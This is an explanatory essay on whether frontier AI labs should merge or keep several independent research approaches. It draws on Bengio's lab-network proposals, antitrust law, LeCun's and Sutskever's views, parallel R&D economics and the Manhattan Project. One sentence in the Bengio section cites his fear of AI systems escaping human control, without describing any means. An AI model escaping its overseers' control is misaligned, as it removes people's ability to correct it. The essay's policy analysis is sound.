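Some people think the number of organisations is the wrong thing to argue about. One group says a single authority could fund or coordinate several teams, which would keep several approaches going without rival companies. Another group thinks that today's labs all depend on large language models, so it matters little whether they merge, and that the money should go to people trying something else.

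### One authority, several teams

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has proposed a detailed version of the first view. His *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) describes a network of independent non-profit labs in several democracies. Governments would provide most of the funding. Each lab would do its own research and share the results with the other labs but not the public. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the labs, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power and some of their funding. In comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio likened the labs to academic labs doing classified work.

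His main purpose is defence. He fears AI systems that escape human control, and wants several trustworthy systems of similar ability so that one lab's mistake or one country's slide into dictatorship would not be decisive. He also argues that research moves faster when groups pursue different approaches independently and share what they find. Commercial labs keep important discoveries from their rivals, which he thinks slows everyone down. He notes that the first advances behind deep learning came from just a few labs. That suggests a handful of groups can be enough, but those labs mostly published their work, so anyone could build on it or find the mistakes. Far fewer people could do that with research from a classified network.

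Sharing would nearly eliminate the adoption lag, but it might also make the labs more alike. If every director can see that one lab's method is ahead, most will be tempted to drop their own and copy it. Secrecy between rivals accidentally prevents some of this copying, because a lab that doesn't know it is behind keeps working on its own idea. Bengio's design offers some protection, because the labs would be independent and nobody could order all of them to switch.

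Bengio kept the idea of a network in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a later paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, a policy forum. He cited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model of a body that governments fund at arm's length, and he thought outright nationalisation of the American labs unlikely. In October 2025 he was still urging Canada to join other democracies in building new forms of AI (The Logic, 2025).

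A month later he co-authored *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a plan for mid-sized economies. They would share pretraining, data cleaning and expert labelling, then concentrate their research on promising methods that don't depend on matching American scale. This division is sensible because it merges the work that is mostly duplicated and leaves room for a different approach to the rest.

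The problem for a coalition of this kind is a shortage of chips. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, which leaves about 5 percent for everyone else. If those shares held at the end of 2025, when chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, all the countries other than the United States and China together had about two million. OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million. Much of the two million was also in use for other work, and by the plan's own account, keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. The coalition therefore looks more likely to find a neglected method than to overtake the American labs using the methods those labs already pursue.

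Forethought describes a fuller version of the mixed form that would merge only pretraining. One Western project would pretrain all frontier models and check them for catastrophic risks, and the rules would forbid it to sell anything. More than five companies would refine the models and sell access to them. The aim is to end the race to pretrain ever larger models without giving one organisation control over how people use them.

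The direct saving in compute would be small. OpenAI put 9.6 percent of its 2024 research compute spending into final training runs. If five labs with equal budgets each spent that share, replacing their runs with one shared run of the same size would save four-fifths of it, or a little under 8 percent of their combined research compute. They could instead put all five shares into one run five times as large. The project could save more by also taking over the experiments that come before pretraining, but those are the experiments in which someone might try a new kind of network. Five companies refining the same model would try five ways of doing reinforcement learning, but they would all start from one design that one director chose, and any flaws in it would affect all five.

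This first view would lose support if single funders have usually started with several approaches and then closed all but one before the results justified it, while separately funded rivals kept theirs going. State programs that paid for several teams, including contests among AI teams, are the obvious place to look. Bengio's position in particular would also lose support if labs that shared everything settled on the same method within a year or two.

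### Why rivals can't simply divide the work

In principle the labs could coordinate without government involvement. One might take formal proofs and another continual learning, and they could swap results every month. Each method would have a well-funded team, and nobody would repeat the others' failures. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

The law is more favorable to joint research than this might suggest. Under the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, courts can't treat a joint research venture as automatically illegal. They have to weigh its effects on competition, taking worldwide capacity into account where appropriate, so Chinese labs might count as competitors too. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days, anyone who wins an antitrust suit over the venture can recover only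 actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. The act covers joint experiments and the exchange of research information, so labs could probably pool their failed results under it. They rarely do, probably more because of commercial advantage than because of the law.

Dividing up the field is harder. The act doesn't protect an agreement to allocate a market, or one that restricts a partner's research outside the venture, unless that research restriction is reasonably needed to stop someone misusing confidential information. Two labs may split the tasks in a set of joint experiments. But if one promises to stay out of continual learning altogether because the other is working on it, that promise probably falls outside the act. It might still be legal, but a court would judge it under the ordinary rules, with triple damages if the labs lost.

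The labs also have little official guidance on which collaborations antitrust law allows. CEI, a free-market think tank, notes that in its final weeks the previous administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration among competitors without replacing them. The Justice Department and the FTC were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that such uncertainty discourages the labs from cooperating even on safety.

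A lawsuit in September gave them another reason for caution. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together so safety work could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", though not to a company slowing down on its own, because under such an agreement subscribers would get less for their money.

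Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin the work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The suit is about pace, and filing it doesn't show whether the companies broke the law. But its argument could easily extend to labs dividing research among themselves. If only one lab worked on continual learning, its customers could say they had lost the benefit of competition.

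In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on whether the law should give special protection to AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate new releases for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that courts may weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, citing a Supreme Court decision about professional engineers.

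The Chamber didn't ask about dividing research, where the last objection would probably have less force. Labs that split up the work to get better products sooner would be claiming a benefit to customers, which antitrust courts do weigh. The hard part would be showing that one lab per method produces those products sooner than several labs competing on each.

Washington doesn't seem eager to exempt AI labs from antitrust law. Senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But when AI companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A narrower bill would protect labs that work together against security threats, such as rivals extracting a model's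 capabilities. Schnabel and Crane (2026) support that aim in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, but the bill wouldn't let labs divide up their research.

A government that pays for the research can avoid much of this difficulty by contracting with different teams for different methods, because the teams don't have to promise each other anything. So if anyone is to coordinate the American labs' research, a public funder is better placed to do it than the labs themselves.

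### The same bet everywhere

The second view gets its technical premise from people who helped create modern AI but no longer believe in its main method. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. In May 2024, while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he publicly advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI systems not to work on language models. These models learn to predict text, and LeCun argues that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal simulation that lets it predict the effects of its actions and plan accordingly.

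LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and he is trying to build such a system at AMI Labs. His preferred method trains a network on video and other sensory data. The network predicts an abstract summary of the next frame rather than every pixel, because predicting every pixel is hopeless when leaves are blowing in the wind. A system that has learned to ignore the leaves should be better at predicting that a glass is about to fall off a table.

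Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, is less dismissive of language models. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he said that the field was returning to an age of research after an age of scaling that began around 2020. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then stop improving. He thought the models generalise much worse than people do and that a hundred times more scale would not transform them. He also complained that scaling had made everyone do the same thing, leaving more companies than ideas.

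Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded in June 2024, set out to build a safe superintelligent system without selling other products along the way. He told Patel that it had raised $3 billion and was pursuing a different technical approach, centred on how models generalise, but gave few details. He argued that researchers don't need the largest computers to show that a new idea works, and pointed out that the inventors of the Transformer used at most 64 chips of the time for any one experiment. This is a fair point about the first demonstration, but it is less reassuring about the next stage, when a lab needs to find out whether the idea still works at full size.

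The two companies had together raised about $4 billion, or 0.6 percent of what America's biggest technology companies were expected to spend in 2026. If LeCun and Sutskever are even partly right, an extra billion dollars for an unusual method is probably worth more than an extra billion for another large language model. A government could provide that money without interfering with the existing labs.

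Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, gave the main reply at Davos in January 2026, in an interview with Kantrowitz, *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*. He said he didn't share LeCun's view that large models are "just some kind of dead end". He was sure they would be a key component of AGI but unsure whether they would be the only one. He thought the field probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, for example in memory, long-term planning and continual learning. He said DeepMind had so many researchers that it could both scale its existing methods and look for new ones "with maximum force".

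Hassabis had an obvious interest in saying that a large lab can do everything, and Google's record is mixed. Its researchers invented the Transformer, but the company was slow to scale it up, as GPT-3 showed. Still, his distinction between a dead end and a component is important to the merger question. If language models are a component, pooling the labs' chips would speed up a part that everyone needs, and the missing breakthroughs could be added to it. Hassabis hopes, for instance, to combine large models with techniques from AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself. Both a merger and the number of people free to look for the breakthroughs would then still matter.

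Even if LeCun is right, a merger would still matter, because world models run on the same chips as language models. A program that took every GPU would shut out AMI Labs too, while one that set aside a few percent for outsiders might help AMI Labs more than the present market does. The second view is therefore an argument about who gets chips and money, which a merger would change.

People who hold this view would have to revise it if language models, with better training and more compute, learned continuously from experience or planned reliably in unfamiliar physical settings. They should also doubt it if well-funded alternatives had still produced little after several years. The view would be weakened in a different way if measurements showed that the labs' models and research are less alike than LeCun and Sutskever suppose. But some results will be hard to interpret. If a lab adds a memory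 and a planner to a language model and the combination works, LeCun could say he was right about what was missing, and Hassabis could say he was right about the language model as a component.

The case for funding methods other than language models also depends on the target date. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with physical skill and all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics as Einstein did. He put it five to ten years away, which leaves time for a new method to overtake language models. If the target is a system that can do most office work in two years' time, P(t) depends almost entirely on language models, and the case for spending heavily on anything else is much weaker.

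## When a second approach pays for itself

A funder who can't tell whether LeCun or Hassabis is right about language models can back one method, back several at once, or back one and try another if it fails. Economists have been comparing these options since the 1950s, mostly for military aircraft. Much of their arithmetic also applies to AI labs, and it gives a rough idea of how much variety is worth and how large a merger's benefits would have to be to make up for losing it.

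### Nelson's fighter plane

The work began at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Its economists thought the Air Force ran research too centrally and tried to specify whole weapons before development started, according to Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011). They preferred to start several designs and drop the weaker ones as results came in. One of them, Richard Nelson, turned this into a model in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), using the atomic bomb as an illustration. In 1961 he published a worked example about a fighter plane, which F. M. Scherer reviews in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011).

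Suppose the Air Force has several possible designs for a new fighter. Building and flying a prototype of one costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The test shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good. If the Air Force builds one prototype and finishes it whatever the test shows, the expected cost is

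10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million,

and the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months.

Now let it build n prototypes at once and finish a good one if there is one. All n are poor with probability 0.6^n, so

cost = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6^n, and time = 40 + 30 × 0.6^n.

The last column of the table adds $1 million for every month the project takes, which is Nelson's price for delay.

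| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost with delay at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one. The second costs $10 million, but there is a 24 percent chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the first design is poor and the second good, in which case it saves $50 million. Its average saving is therefore $12 million, more than it costs. The third prototype saves only $7.2 million on average, because it helps only when the first two designs are both poor. It is still worth building because it also lets the project finish more than four months sooner.

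A fourth prototype would be worth having only if a month were worth more than about $2.2 million, and a fifth only above about $4.8 million. This rapid decline is typical. Lenfle notes that the RAND researchers found little benefit in going beyond three or four parallel trials. If that held for AI, going from one independent approach to two would matter far more than going from four to five, so merging five labs into two or three would lose much less than merging them into one. But the fighter designs each had a 40 percent chance of being good. When every approach is a long shot, the benefits of adding more fall much more slowly.

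Nelson's broad conclusion from the model was that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". He also insisted that parallel approaches aren't duplication, because the designs differ.

### One after another

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the obvious alternative of building one prototype at a time and switching to a different design if the first proved poor. If the Air Force tries up to three designs this way, and finishes the third whatever its test shows, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than any parallel plan, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building three prototypes at once costs $10.4 million more and finishes about 19 months sooner, so it is the better choice if a month is worth more than about $540,000.

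He also objects to a fixed price for delay. A late project loses the benefits it would have brought in the meantime, so the number of approaches should rise with the value of the result. A company counts only the benefits it can charge for. Scherer therefore argues that society should usually want more parallel approaches than a profit-seeking firm would pay for, although rivalry to be first may narrow the gap. Capable AI would presumably bring large benefits that its maker can't capture, so a public funder has reason to back more approaches than any single lab would.

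A funder can try ideas in waves instead of all at once. In one of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5 percent chance of success and the funder wants a 95 percent chance overall within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one succeeds. In another example, where each trial has a 1 percent chance of success, using two waves instead of one raises profits substantially, but a third and fourth add little. The case for waves is stronger when later projects can use lessons from earlier ones. If projects running at the same time can share lessons, that favors running them together, but rival labs mostly give up this benefit by keeping secrets.

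Scherer's tradeoff between money and time needs adjusting for an AI lab, because a lab pays for its chips whether it tests one idea or five. Testing ideas in series therefore saves little money, and the main constraint is how many chips each test gets. Suppose five tests each take a month on all of a lab's chips and nothing else delays them. If the lab runs them in series, they finish after one, two, three, four and five months. If it runs them all at once, each gets a fifth of the chips and all five finish after five months, so series is clearly better.

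Parallel work helps only because experiments take human work as well as computing time, and a person working on one idea usually can't speed up the work on another. So a merged program that used all its computer chips on one idea at a time would do well if researchers spent most of each experiment waiting for results, and badly if they spent most of it thinking.

### Cheap tests and slow learning

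Nelson recommended parallel development to the Air Force only when the technical advance was large, there was considerable doubt about which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* also limits the strategy to cases where early work can reduce the uncertainty substantially. Lenfle quotes Nelson as saying that the strategy suits projects that can't wait for one approach to fail before trying the next. If there is no hurry, Nelson thought, it is better to do more background research first.

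Frontier AI clearly faces uncertainty and time pressure, but it is less certain to have cheap, informative tests. The cost of testing matters a lot. In the fighter example, the second prototype saves an average of $12 million and 7.2 months. If it cost $40 million instead of $10 million, it would be worth building only if each month saved were worth nearly $4 million or more.

AI labs also divide their spending differently from the Air Force in Nelson's analysis. His three-prototype plan spends about a third of its budget on testing and the rest on finishing the chosen design. At OpenAI, final training runs took only about a tenth of research compute in 2024, although many of the experiments probably refined a method the lab had already chosen. A wrong choice therefore wastes relatively little money on the final run, so the saving that made Nelson's second prototype free mostly disappears.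 A second approach has to save time or find something the first would have missed.

The economist Burton Klein, also at RAND, described the opposite extreme in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962). Suppose a system costs $100 million to develop and nobody can improve on the first guess about it without spending the whole sum. The funder would have to back whatever looked best at the start, or pay for two complete systems as insurance. If large AI models are like this, because small experiments can't predict what a huge run will do, there is a strong case for putting everything into one run.

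Klein thought that ambitious development work was rarely like this. RAND had done about fifty case studies of military projects. Of six fighter planes, four ended up with a different engine than planned, five needed extensive changes to the airframe, and only one kept both its planned technology and its planned role. In ten of twelve airborne radar programs, the work after the first full-scale test cost several times as much as everything before it. The radar figures support parallel work, since a funder could reach a revealing test for a small part of the final cost. But they also show how many problems remained after that test, so a design that did well in it might easily have turned out worse than one the funder had dropped.

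In *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects* (1971), William Abernathy looked for the rate of learning that best explained the choices and outcomes in 21 real projects, and found that it was fairly slow. Slow learning makes it more expensive to fund several approaches, because the funder must support several teams for longer before it can safely close any of them.

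Two years earlier, Abernathy and Richard Rosenbloom's *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969) had described three benefits of pursuing approaches in parallel: better information for the final choice, other options if the favourite disappoints, and a hedge against outright failure. Lenfle reports that the two also thought competing teams might work harder and the organisation would learn a wider range of skills. They studied real projects and simulated the decision, and concluded that managers could collect the figures needed to choose between parallel and series work, and that ignoring those figures was costly. The director of a merged AI program could collect them for the whole field, which no single lab can do.

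Parallel trials also lose their value when the tests are unrealistic. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* reports a simulation in which teams search a large space of possible designs. Some teams start in several places and pick the best result, while others adjust one design as they learn. If unforeseen factors matter and the teams can't run trials in realistic conditions, adjusting one design works better. Running more trials may even become less worthwhile as the project gets more complex, since each trial reveals less. A lab that judges a new network design by a small model's benchmark score is in roughly this position. Labs' forecasts from small runs are fairly good for ordinary changes to a known recipe, but probably worse for the unfamiliar methods that diverse research is meant to find.

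### Five labs with an idea each

A simple example with invented numbers shows what rival labs gain from being different. Suppose that the next large advance depends on one new idea, and that each of five labs has a 20 percent chance of holding the right one. If the labs' chances are independent, at least one has it with probability

1 − 0.8^5 = 67 percent.

If all five labs always make the same bet, the chance is only 20 percent, however many labs there are. If they share one bet half the time and choose independently the other half, the chance is the average of 20 percent and the figure for full independence. That average is 44 percent, between what two and three independent labs would achieve. A merged program with a single research plan would have to beat whichever figure applies.

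The benefit of variety depends on how uncertain the labs are, as the next table shows.

| Chance that each lab is right | Five labs, independent | Same bet half the time | Same bet always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 20% | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 50% | 97% | 73% | 50% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 90% | 80% |

Merging the labs loses little if each is likely to succeed, but if each has only a 5 percent chance, independent attempts make at least one success more than four times as likely. Two people who accept the same figures for how alike the labs are can therefore disagree about merging if one thinks the current recipe will suffice and the other thinks it lacks a big breakthrough.

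The merged program would also get its results sooner. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a separate lab needs 12 months to test an idea and a merged program with 3.5 times the chips needs about eight. The merged program tries one idea at a time, and any lab or program that fails picks a new idea with the same 20 percent chance of success. As before, rival labs make the same bet in half of the rounds, in all of them, or in none, depending on the case.

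| Months since the start | Merged program, one idea at a time | Rivals, always the same bet | Rivals, same bet half the time | Rivals, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 20% | 20% | 44% | 67% |
| 16 | 36% | 20% | 44% | 67% |
| 24 | 49% | 36% | 68% | 89% |

The merged program leads for the first four months after its first result, and then falls behind any set of rivals that differ reasonably often. To be ahead at month 16, it needs rivals that share a bet about two-thirds of the time, and at month 24 over 80 percent of the time. So the case for a merged program with one plan rests mostly on very early dates or very similar labs. (Some economists have argued that competing firms choose projects that are too alike, which would help it.)

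The result depends on the program's judgement, though. If the best researchers from five labs, knowing about every lab's failures, could raise the chance of picking the right idea from 20 to 30 percent, the program's chance of success would reach 51 percent at month 16 and 66 percent at month 24. It would then lead the half-alike rivals at month 16 and almost match them at month 24. Nobody knows whether a merger would improve judgement that much, and it might well make it worse by silencing people who disagree with the director.

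A merged program could instead run several teams. In the best case, its director would give five teams five different ideas, and the program would match the independent labs' 67 percent at month 12, well above the 44 percent for rivals that copy each other half the time.

Scherer simulated research as throwing darts at a board of 100 hidden prizes. He made a few of the prizes enormous because the top tenth of real innovations earn between 48 and 93 percent of all the profits. A dart won nothing if an earlier one had already hit the same prize, and this happened to about 36 of 100 random throws. He warned that the overlap could be worse when one organisation launches all the trials, because it may favour certain broad approaches.

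Accidental overlap matters much less when there are few labs. If five labs each picked at random from ten equally promising ideas, they would cover about four on average, and a director who assigned each lab a different idea would add only about one more. The labs overlap heavily only if they share beliefs about which ideas are promising, and a director may share those beliefs too.

### Who has to say yes

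An idea also needs somebody to approve it. In the 1980s the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations by how many people can accept a project and how many can block it. Suppose that a research chief accepts 60 percent of the good ideas that come along and 20 percent of the bad ones. Now add a second chief who judges independently and is just as fallible. If a researcher whom one chief turns down can go to the other, a good idea gets through unless both reject it, so the pair accept

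1 − 0.4² = 84 percent of good ideas and 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent of bad ones.

If both chiefs must agree, they accept 0.6² = 36 percent of the good ideas and 0.2² = 4 percent of the bad.

Rival labs resemble the first rule, and a program with several layers of approval resembles the second. Which works better depends on how much a good idea is worth compared with the loss from a bad one. If 10 of 100 proposals are good, one chief would fund 6 good ideas and 18 bad ones. Two chiefs who can each approve a proposal alone would fund 8.4 good and 32.4 bad. Two who must agree would fund 3.6 of each. Compared with one chief, the looser rule funds 2.4 more good ideas and 14.4 more bad ones, so it is better if a good idea is worth more than six times the loss from a bad one. The stricter rule funds 2.4 fewer good ideas and 14.4 fewer bad ones, so it is better below that ratio.

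In AI research the ratio is probably well above six, at least for ideas that a team can test on a few thousand chips. A method that works can improve every later model, while a method that fails uses up some experiments and a few people's time. But if the total number of chips is fixed, the looser rule spreads them over about 41 projects instead of 24. Each project then gets about 40 percent fewer chips, and some good ideas may fail because nobody tested them at the right size.

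If the two chiefs always agree, they accept 60 and 20 percent, the same as one chief alone. A merged program could also copy the looser rule by giving each team leader a budget to spend without permission. Government programs often require several officials to sign instead, but they don't have to.

*Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), by the same two economists, finds that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralised system. A very able person at the top greatly improves appointments throughout the system, and a poor one presumably does similar damage. A merged program might therefore be run very well for some years and badly for others, while rival labs are less likely to be all well run or all badly run at the same time. If half of all research directors were good and the labs chose theirs independently, at least one of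 five labs would have a good one 97 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a single program. However, that director would have only one lab's chips to work with.

### Stepping on toes

Growth economists have their own way of describing duplicated research, with one number. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) applies the standard model to AI:

rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β).

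R is the total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out. The exponent λ is the "stepping on toes" parameter. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is less than 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate, because people working at the same time partly repeat each other's work.

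Estimates of λ for research in general range from about 0.2 to 1. At 0.75, a fivefold increase in effort makes progress 3.3 times as fast, and at 0.2 only 1.4 times as fast. The range is wide because λ is very hard to separate from β. The number of researchers and the level of technology have both risen for decades, so when output per researcher falls, the cause could be crowding or harder problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about very rapid AI progress, shows how the estimate of β depends on the value assumed for λ. With λ set at 1, an estimate for the whole economy from 1930 to 2015 puts β at 3.1. With λ at 0.75, the paper's formula for steady growth implies a β of about 2.3, and the historical data fit either pair.

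Tadepalli says that AI data can't identify λ separately either. He estimates the ratio of efficiency gains to growth in research effort at 1.07, but that ratio combines λ with β and a third parameter.

A low λ is weaker evidence for merging than it may look, because researchers inside one organisation also wait for each other's results and get in each other's way. Merging five labs doesn't change the total research effort, so it helps only if the merged staff repeat less of each other's work. If λ is 0.75 and a merger removed all the crowding, five labs' worth of effort would count as 5 instead of 3.3, a gain of half. The gain would be the same if all five labs had been running identical experiments for about 41 percent of their work and the merger ended the repetition. With λ at 0.2, the gain would be 3.6-fold and the implied overlap about 90 percent. These are upper limits, because a merger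 would not remove the crowding that occurs within a single organisation.

The model also adds up all research effort as if it were interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies, implausibly, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Treating effort this way also means the model can't distinguish five teams working on one method from five teams working on five different methods. It may capture some of the waste from duplication, but not the benefit of variety.

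### When size beats variety

Variety is less valuable if a lab needs many chips to learn anything useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over three years, these rates compound to factors of about 3.4 and 15.6. If many improvements help only large models, a small lab can neither discover them nor benefit much from them, and pooling chips could raise the quality of every researcher's ideas.

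This evidence supports economies of scale, but it is weaker on whether to merge. The gap between "small scale" and "the frontier" is presumably far larger than the 3.5-fold increase that a merger would give the leading lab. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which fits poorly with the estimate. They add that attempts to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute have been inconclusive. If the two are poor substitutes, a shortage of chips may be limiting much of the labs' talent, and a merger that moved chips to the best researchers would help more.

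The minimum size of a useful test probably matters more to the answer than any of these estimates. The next table uses Epoch AI's chip counts to show how many tests of a given size the five big American labs could run at once if they devoted every chip to research, and how many a merged program could run. The percentages are the chances that at least one test succeeds if each has an independent 20 percent chance.

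| Chips needed for one useful test | Five separate labs | Merged program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million H100 equivalents | 10 tests, 89% | 12 tests, 93% |
| 1 million | 3 tests, 49% | 6 tests, 74% |
| 2 million | 0 tests, 0% | 3 tests, 49% |

If a useful test needs half a million chips or fewer, merging adds almost nothing. If it needs two million, separate labs can't run one, but the merged program can try three different ideas at once. A merger would then increase variety as well as scale, unless the director used every chip on a single run.

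These figures overstate the compute available for research under both arrangements, because many of the chips serve customers. The labs could also reach a threshold without merging, by renting chips or waiting for next year's. A lab with 1.2 million chips would pass two million in under six months if its compute tripled each year. A high threshold therefore favours a merger only briefly, unless it rises as fast as the labs' compute.

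The first demonstration of a new idea has sometimes needed very few chips, as with the Transformer, and only the later full-size tests need a great many. This suggests keeping the early search spread among many teams and pooling chips only for the few ideas that survive it, which is close to what Nelson recommended for fighter aircraft.

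## How the Manhattan Project used parallel approaches

The Manhattan Project is Nelson's illustration and the usual model for a national AI program. It built the first nuclear weapons between 1942 and 1945. The Army ran it for most of that time and spent about $2.2 billion, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history (Gosling 2010). One authority controlled the money and priorities but kept several methods going for most of the war, so the project is a good test of whether a consolidated program can pursue several approaches at once, as rival labs do by accident.

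### What the scientists had to make

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. A neutron splits one nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split more nuclei. This chain reaction keeps growing if the piece of material is larger than its critical mass, because few enough neutrons then escape through the surface. In 1942 two materials looked suitable for a bomb.

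Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is about one percent heavier and chemically identical, so a plant has to separate the two by weight. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas against a barrier with millions of tiny holes per square inch, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often. The best possible gain from one pass is the square root of the ratio of the molecules' weights, √(352/349), or about 1.0043. To go from 0.7 to 90 percent, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 has to rise about 1,280-fold, which takes at least

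ln(1,280) / ln(1.0043) ≈ 1,670 passes.

Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones curve more tightly and land in a separate collector. A centrifuge spins a gas containing uranium so that the heavier molecules drift outward. Thermal diffusion puts the uranium between a hot surface and a cold one, and the lighter molecules gather near the hot one.

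Using plutonium avoided the need to separate uranium isotopes. A nuclear reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. But nobody had yet made enough plutonium to see.

The scientists also didn't know how much of either material a bomb would need. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who had just taken charge, asked the Chicago physicists how accurate their estimate was. He hoped it was good to within 25 or 50 percent, but they told him it was good to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for between ten and a thousand guests.

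### Five routes and no favourite

By spring 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime science office, had to tell President Roosevelt which methods to build. He relied on James Conant, the president of Harvard and chair of the uranium committee. On 14 May Conant wrote to Bush that five methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could put one of them six months or a year behind another. If they discarded two or three now, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". (Lenfle, who quotes the letter, elsewhere dates it to April, but May fits better with the committee's meeting on 23 May.) Scherer reports that the planners expected each method to cost about $100 million.

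Historians count the routes differently. Gosling lists four at the May meeting: gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge, electromagnetic separation and plutonium. Counts of five probably include a second type of plutonium reactor, which used heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them.

Conant recommended pursuing all the methods at once, a program that Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb* calls "Napoleonic" and that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Backing only one method might have produced no bomb. His main concern was Germany, because he thought its scientists might be as much as a year ahead and that a delay of three months could be fatal. He also wanted to avoid a row. He told Bush that scientists whose method was rejected, "disheartened and discontented people," might complain to the country's leading physicists or to the public. Hershberg says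 that Conant made the recommendation in despair at the lack of consensus.

Conant later played down his own part. In *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (Groueff, 1965), he insists that the committee made the recommendation, that he didn't vote, and that the members hedged by saying an all-out effort made sense if the urgency justified it, which only the president could judge. Roosevelt approved on 17 June and asked Bush whether he had the money.

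The committee was right to distrust its own rankings. Gosling and Scherer record how expert opinion moved between 1941 and 1944:

| When | Who judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee | Build gaseous diffusion; dismiss the centrifuge, electromagnetic separation, thermal diffusion and plutonium |
| December 1941 | American planners | Gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge look best |
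| Autumn 1942 | Conant's committee | Electromagnetic separation leads; some members consider backing it alone |
| November 1942 | The Army's policy committee, then Conant's | Electromagnetic separation and plutonium ahead of gaseous diffusion; cancel the centrifuge |
| December 1942 | A review led by the chemical engineer Warren Lewis | Gaseous diffusion first; build only a small electromagnetic plant |
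| Summer 1943 | Groves | Double the electromagnetic plant and use gaseous diffusion to feed it |
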